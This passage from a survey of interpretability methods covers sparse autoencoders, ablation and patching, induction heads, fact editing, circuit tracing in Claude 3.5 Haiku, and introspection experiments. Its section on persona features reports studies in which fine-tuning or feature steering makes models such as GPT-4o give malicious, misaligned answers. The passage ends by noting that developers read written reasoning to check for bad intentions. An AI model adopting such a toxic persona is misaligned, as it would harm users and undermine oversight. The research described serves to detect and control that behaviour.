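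It also matters which part of the SAE was random. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore a better baseline for these two measures, and it did worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90.

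The soft-frozen decoder is not entirely random, because its directions can still change substantially during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the decoder keeps much of its performance even when its directions can change only a little.

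They compare this to lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its weights barely change. After 5% of training, an ordinary SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they started. This shows that good reconstruction does not require the directions to move far, but it does not show where they end up after full training.

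The editing score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing test, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The small gap between trained and partly random SAEs on that model therefore mostly shows that none of them could edit much. The near-tie between the trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder on layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5 there.

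The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word. But on the probing test for Gemma, the frozen encoder still achieved about three fifths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance, especially since the activations come from a model that has learned about it. A probing score of 0.64 is therefore not evidence that the encoder learned anything from training. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the evidence supports that description.

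### How reliable the benchmarks are

The three headline gaps are also close to the measurement noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each test in the standard SAEBench suite five times on the same SAE and calculated the smallest difference that two single runs could reliably detect. It was 0.035 for probing with one latent, slightly more than the gap of 0.03 between 0.69 and 0.72. For automated interpretability it was 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 is probably real, although the two studies scored latents somewhat differently. For editing it was only 0.004, but the editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 over three seeds, so a lead of 0.01 is well within the variation between seeds.

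Chanin also tested the benchmarks on artificial activations with known features. Probing scores generally rose with SAE quality, which supports using them for rough comparisons. But the probing test was often too easy. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features when the probe could use 16 latents, although the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

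Two other benchmarks did much worse. One measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, and it ranked a perfect SAE built from the true features below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other measures whether removing latents damages the classifier for one concept without affecting classifiers for related concepts. With 50 or more latents removed, its score fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE would look better than a finished one. Chanin recommends dropping both benchmarks. When benchmarks can rank SAEs in the wrong order, a tie with a random baseline is poor evidence about the SAEs.

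### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Some tests already distinguish trained networks clearly from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the data. A random network also cannot provide much of this structure by passing on its input, because a single move contains little information about where the other pieces are.

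Another approach is to test how a latent affects the model's output. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its training doesn't ensure that this effect is sensible. Bricken and colleagues found that it often is. Their base64 latent made base64 characters more likely to come next, and when they fixed a latent at a high value, the model produced matching text. They also asked a language model to guess from a latent's explanation which tokens the latent promotes. The guesses were right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for individual neurons and 50% for chance. The later layers of a random network are untrained, so there is no reason to expect them to turn a base64 latent into base64 predictions.

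If changing a latent changes the model's output, that is good evidence that the model uses the information in the latent. It is weaker evidence that the latent's direction is one of the model's own units, because the soft-frozen SAEs on Gemma could also be used to edit outputs.

A random baseline shows how well a method does without the thing it claims to find, but not how well it could do. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provided an upper reference point for one task, in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives an object. They used labels to construct a direction for each relevant property, such as the recipient's name, and confirmed that these directions could control the model's answers. Sparse autoencoders found interpretable latents for the same task but controlled the model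 less well than the constructed directions did. They tended to miss a property if another one at the same place in the network was slightly stronger, and they split simple yes-or-no properties into many latents without a clear meaning.

Retraining tests more directly whether SAEs find a network's own units. If they do, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same directions. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of latents reappeared when they retrained an SAE with a different random seed. The rest could still describe the activations usefully, but they can hardly all be the network's only true units. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features", and left open whether features are just a useful abstraction.

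## Removing and patching parts of language models

A probe only reads a model's activations, so it cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. In ablation and patching, researchers change part of a model while it runs and measure the effect on the output. This gives better evidence than probing of what the part does, but the change often affects the rest of the model too. This problem matters for the best-known explanation of in-context learning, a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt.

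### What an ablation changes

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to these vectors. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, takes a weighted average of information from them and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

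Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros (*zero ablation*), its average output over many prompts (*mean ablation*) or its output on some other prompt (*resample ablation*). *Activation patching* also copies activations from another prompt, but researchers choose that prompt to differ from the original in a particular way. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a model processes "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation copied from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. If the model then answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling locations.

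Suppose a head outputs 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and both are equally common. The later layers have learned to use values around 5. On a plural sentence, zero ablation lowers the output from 6 to 0, and most of that change is unrelated to plurals. Accuracy may drop just because the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes the information about whether the subject is plural but keeps the output at its average. Patching from a singular sentence gives a normal value of 4, but it also copies anything else the head encodes about that sentence, such as its length.

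Removing part of a model also changes what the rest computes. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before passing it to each layer, so removing one large contribution makes the others relatively larger.

### Induction heads

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model tends to predict "sat". Two attention heads in different layers can produce this behavior. The earlier head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the later head attends to the token that followed the first "cat", which is "sat", and raises its logit. This later head is called an *induction head*. The same mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

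*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. The paper counted heads that match similar tokens as induction heads, along with those that match identical ones. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from a longer context.

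In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The theory predicts this because the mechanism needs two attention layers.

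Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that both changes could have a common cause. At that point in training, a model might learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would enable other mechanisms too. They therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Attention weights come from comparing a vector for the current token with a *key* vector k for each candidate token, and the change let every head mix a token's key with its predecessor's:

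k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This shows that induction heads are enough for a large improvement, but other mechanisms could still matter in large models.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also did more abstract things. One took part in translation, and another helped label lines such as "purple frog" by category, placing about 65% of its attention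 on earlier examples of the same category.

### A competing mechanism

Other researchers found heads that seem to encode a whole task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". The average output of certain heads over many such prompts forms a *function vector*, which can make the model give opposites even when the prompt has no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, they showed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that these no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output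 with its average over correct prompts:

score = P(correct answer after the replacement) − P(correct answer before it).

If the replacement raises the probability of "late" from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, so the two kinds of head are mostly distinct. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top heads of each kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, so removing the top induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism.

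Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation on 1–20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They had not used these tasks to compute the function-vector scores. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing function-vector heads lowered it further still, especially in larger models. They then repeated the test, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

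This is good evidence that induction heads add little to few-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks demonstrated by a few examples) as long as the strongest function-vector heads are intact. It does not show which mechanism is responsible when a head acts as both an induction head and a function-vector head. The selection also favors function-vector heads somewhat, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks only partly removes this advantage.

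### Why the earlier evidence pointed to induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the metric. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between two positions, which can grow without the model learning any task. For example, a character's name is easier to predict late in a story, after it has appeared several times. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. The evidence therefore supports the original hypothesis better for the loss difference than for few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two, but later work often called both "in-context learning".

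Later ablation studies did measure few-shot accuracy and still found that induction heads mattered, so a difference in metric cannot explain their results. Those studies were confounded because they did not account for heads that score high on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt got a similar result until they excluded those heads.

The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference grew with model size. This looks like a regime shift, although function-vector scores did not rise steadily with size. They were low in the smallest model, which may be too small to form function-vector heads, but also in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so architecture may matter too.

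### What induction heads contribute during training

An ablation of a finished model cannot show whether a head was useful earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

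Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, which fits this account. Alternatively, a head may keep doing induction alongside other things, so that its induction score falls only because its attention is more spread out. Researchers could test the stepping-stone account directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

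Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, encouraged induction instead. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short snippets, in the simplest case 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. They used the same compute for each model as for a comparison model trained on ordinary text alone. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text alone had the earlier and stronger induction peaks.

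The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot performance at any size. On tasks similar to those of Yin and Steinhardt, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text did best. More induction activity is therefore not enough to improve in-context learning. The snippets also displaced natural text and raised perplexity at every size, from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest model, which may have hidden a small benefit.

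Sabry and Belz also found that ablating induction heads lowered the few-shot score of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. They don't describe excluding function-vector heads, so their result is closer to Yin and Steinhardt's test without exclusions, despite the apparent conflict between the two papers. They also chose the top 2% of heads within each layer, which came to one of the 24 heads in each of the 30 layers, and only 12 of those 30 heads had a positive induction score. The random baseline was also noisy. Removing random heads raised the score of the smallest model trained on ordinary text by 17%.

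### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating part of a model may have little effect because the part does little, or because other parts make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separated these cases in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

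When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that normally adds 10 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 3.

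Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected they came from *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. The experiment covered whole layers on one kind of prompt, so it does not show how strongly individual heads compensate for one another.

Compensation also complicates the comparison of induction and function-vector heads. If other heads can replace induction heads more easily, an ablation will make induction heads look less important than they normally are. Comparing the direct and total effects would help detect this. Another control is to hold later components at their normal values during the ablation, but that also blocks any legitimate influence the head has through later layers, so neither measurement is enough alone. Ablating the suspected backup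 heads too would show whether they were compensating.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related interaction in intact models by comparing what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, over much of the network. The cosine similarity between successive layers' additions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, much further from zero than for random directions in so many dimensions.

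Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's output to test whether the next layer was responding to it. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they shrank it. Ablating the earlier layer therefore also changes the next layer's usual correction, so the total effect reflects the pair of layers more than the earlier layer alone.

They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Many well-known studies of *circuits*, small sets of components that carry out a task, used GPT-2, so their ablation results may not hold for newer models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this idea.

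### Patching a single direction

Researchers who want to locate a concept more precisely than a whole layer can patch one direction. They copy only the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector v:

new activation = activation + (p′ − p)v,

where p and p′ are the projections of the original and the other prompt's activation onto v. *Distributed alignment search* trains v so that the patch produces the desired output. If the patch works, researchers usually conclude that v represents the concept.

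Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show why this conclusion can be wrong. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and the signal passes only through the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but never changes.

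Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the unit that carries the signal. Instead, the patch uses the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

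Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was again to identify which of two people receives an object. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers patched between sentences that listed the two names in opposite orders, to make the model prefer "John". In the table, 0% means no effect and 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name.

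| Patch in feed-forward layer 8 | Effect |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

Much of the learned direction's effect thus depended on a part of the hidden activation that has no effect on the layer's output. This part makes up at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions, so many such directions can exist. Removing this part is a useful control because a direction that the model uses should keep its effect. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which was 140.7% before a similar test and 127.5% after.

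Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The first objection is partly convincing for the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, so the network's behavior alone does not identify a single true direction. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the rotated description is less natural.

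In November 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) supported the second objection by proving that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, the sum is exact. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 4, which is the sum of the effects of patching the misleading direction (+4), the perpendicular direction in the first two units (−4) and the third unit (+4).

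Distributed alignment search often uses a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to find parts of the activation that push the output one way and leave out the parts that oppose them. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the input. On film reviews, patching a learned direction in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times that effect. When they changed only the loss, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, patching the learned directions came close to that effect across fourteen models.

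The training objective can create much of the apparent success, as Wu and colleagues argued, but this also supports the warning that a successful patch does not show where a concept is located. Patching the whole activation at the same place is a good control because it involves no training, but it can miss opposing mechanisms if their effects cancel. Patching a single position can also understate an effect if later layers get the same information from other positions.

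### Finding a fact and editing it

Finding where a model stores a fact should show where to change it. *Causal tracing* searches for this location by adding noise to the subject of a prompt and then restoring the original activations at one place. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", but only 0.001 with noise. If restoring the activations in a few middle layers brings back most of the probability, those activations contain information about the answer. The editing method ROME uses causal tracing to choose a feed-forward layer, then changes that layer's weights to insert a new, usually false, fact.

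In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reproduced correctly. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

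These figures partly reflect a lack of variation for tracing to predict, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But because edits work at nearly any layer, a successful edit at the traced layer is only weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other models, datasets and editing methods.

Makelov and colleagues offer a possible reason. They showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a weight change like ROME's, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. Tracing and editing also test different things, since an early layer can supply a fact that a later layer can still override.

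Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to try to bring editing success more in line with tracing results. In the version most like tracing, the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but editing the same early-to-middle layer every time still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. A claim that an edit confirms a fact's location therefore needs a comparison with the same edit at other layers, including ones where tracing finds nothing.

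## Mechanistic claims about frontier models, checked against the four causes

Most of the editing and patching experiments used models that anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar claims about the internals of their deployed models, but they keep the weights private, so outsiders can't rerun those experiments. Outsiders look for the same mechanism in an open model instead. If they don't find it, the original claim may be wrong, or the two models may differ.

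### Unwritten steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model reaches this answer partly in two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They also claim that it plans rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

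The method comes from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and predict what the feed-forward parts of that layer and all later ones will add to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

Here a_k lists the features active at layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) contains their contributions to layer ℓ. Replacing the real feed-forward outputs with these predictions gives a *replacement model* made of features that people can label.

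For Haiku, the transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers add *error nodes* containing whatever the transcoder missed and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version reproduces Haiku's output exactly, but only because of the error nodes. An *attribution graph* then traces how features influence one another and the answer. The researchers prune its weaker connections and group related features by hand. These graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call existence proofs.

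Because a graph describes the replacement model, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested the graphs' predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". In the poem, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature from another poem affected the final word only when done at the line break. The researchers had fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring any of these effects.

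These comparisons partly substitute for a random-direction control, because the same kind of intervention had a different effect on another group of features or at another token. They don't show how often an equally strong intervention on random features would change the answer.

The results depend on the setting, which limits any broader claim. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they miss the mechanism whenever the important step is where the model attends. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model picked that option. Planned rhymes showed up in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan.

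Estimator artifacts are a risk because the shape of a graph depends on the transcoder. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder merged them into the first layer. The number of arrows in a graph is therefore poor evidence for the number of steps in the model, so the evidence for the two-step claim has to come from the interventions.

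The interventions are somewhat confounded. The researchers usually changed several features at once, at whichever layer gave the largest effect, and they inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may never occur in ordinary use. Other components can also compensate for the change and hide a feature's normal role. The "Sacramento" result alone is also consistent with a direct association between California and its capital, and the graph does contain direct connections alongside the two-step path. The inhibition results make it unlikely that the direct connections fully explain the model's answer.

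Ameisen and colleagues ran more general tests of how far the details can be trusted. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

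A regime shift is also possible. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, so at least some mechanisms vary with capability. Much stronger models have since replaced Haiku, and they may use a different mechanism to answer the Dallas question.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) claim in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that such fine-tuning strengthens features for misaligned characters that the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

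They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. Then they compared the latents' activity on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They *steered* the model with each one by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. They took the 40 latents with the strongest effects, searched further over steering strengths, and kept ten. The most effective, the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

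Wang and colleagues included several good controls. They fine-tuned matching models on correct advice, and the change in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Steering the original model with this latent lowered its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets but raised it on almost all the correct-advice ones, which explains why training on bad advice would strengthen the latent.

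The description of the steering method doesn't include a random-direction control, which would have been useful. The ten latents were the best of 1,000, chosen by their effect on the same 44 prompts, so some of their measured effect could be luck.

In August 2026, an outside team, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, supplied a similar control in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the analysis on four open models, fine-tuning each on harmful medical, legal and security advice, then steering the corresponding harmless models with single SAE features. The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers from fine-tuning and from steering. The steering results include only strengths at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

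| Model | Harmful fine-tuning | Steering with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

Vetter and colleagues picked 126 candidate features by their written explanations, and 25 of them caused misalignment. For comparison, they steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the 200 that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened most. The random features' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. They tried extra steering strengths for promising features, which slightly favors the chosen group but can't account for a gap of at least 16-fold.

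A direction found in a model that is already misaligned may only describe the result of training. To avoid this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a group of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared it with random groups of the same size. It argues that this comparison is mandatory because features overlap in superposition, so even a random group will capture parts of many features.

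Setting dependence is less of a concern for this claim than for most, because similar features turned up in five models from four developers. The main limit on its generality is the training data. Vetter and colleagues collected the web documents that most activated three of the persona features and fine-tuned models on tidied versions of them. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, in a run where about a third were incoherent. When the training data was new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model, so both the content and the form of the data seem to matter. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data also hardly activated the toxic persona latent.

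Two measurement problems are a smaller concern, because neither could produce an effect of 62%. Language models graded the answers, and the two teams used different criteria, so their rates aren't comparable. In the open models, each rate came from 240 answers to eight questions, so a single answer changes it by 0.4 percentage points.

Showing that fine-tuning works through these features is harder. In Gemma 3, steering caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so it can push the model further than training normally would. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model comes closer to testing the mechanism, but several different interventions also reduce misalignment. For example, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty in Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Subtracting the features that were most effective at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did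 not reliably remove it. In GPT-4o, no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model, so the toxic persona is at most part of the mechanism.

The open models have 7 to 27 billion parameters, so results from them can't rule out a regime shift in much larger models. The training method also matters. Safety training did not reduce emergent misalignment when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples, but it did reduce it when they used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

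### Reports of injected concepts

Language models can describe their own thoughts fluently, but they may only be imitating the many human descriptions of thoughts in their training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, claims that some Anthropic models can occasionally report a real internal state.

Lindsey put a known state into the model by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector for "all caps", for example, is the activations for a prompt in capital letters minus those for a control prompt. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. When the vector was added at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

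Lindsey points out that a model pushed toward the word "love" may say "love" when asked what it is thinking about, without recognizing its own state. Answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts takes an additional step. In the published example, Opus 4.1 also reported the injection immediately, before its own text could have revealed the concept.

The controls included trials without an injection, nine production versions of Claude, and variants of these trained not to refuse requests. In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place answer "bread" as if Opus 4.1 had written it, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that answer, the model accepted it as intentional. This suggests that the model's judgment depends on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

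Outside researchers have partly replicated the main result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen3 reported injections in up to 54% of coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Without an injection, Qwen3 gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama none in 50. These samples are small enough that the true false-alarm rates could be up to about 10% for Qwen3 and 6% for Llama.

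Injection can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to other questions, which confounds the experiment. When Lederman and Mahowald asked a model whether researchers had injected a thought into a *different* model, it said "yes" at many layers just as often as it did about itself. They concentrated on the layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, Qwen3 said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for its own injected thoughts was always higher at these layers, so some real detection seems to remain.

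The evidence that models recognize *which* concept was injected is weaker. The injected vector makes the model more likely to write the concept's name, so a correct name may be a direct effect of the steering. Models with partial access to the concept should make wrong guesses related to it, but "apple" made up 75% of Qwen3's wrong guesses and was Llama's most common one. Replacing the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word improved naming more than detection at every layer. Naming also got much worse when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer.

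Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. If so, a random direction of similar size should also trigger reports of an injected thought. A random-direction control would then help show whether models can identify the content of an injected thought, but it would be a poor test of whether they really detect the injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found no false alarms in open models across a range of prompts. It traced detection to many directions in the feed-forward layers, which counts against the idea that one simple confounder explains everything. Lindsey advised this project, so it is not a fully independent replication.

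Considerable weaknesses remain. Nothing like concept injection happens in normal use, and the results depend heavily on the prompt and the layer. Excluding incoherent answers is reasonable, but it leaves the rates at some layers based on only a small share of trials.

The effect of scale is also unclear, because comparisons between model generations mix changes in capability with changes in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Introspection may improve with capability, since Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models, but post-training also affects the results. Some older models tended to decline the task, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Macar and colleagues found no detection in models before post-training, and suppressing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%.

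### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for bad intentions. This works only if the text reflects the computation that produces the answer.

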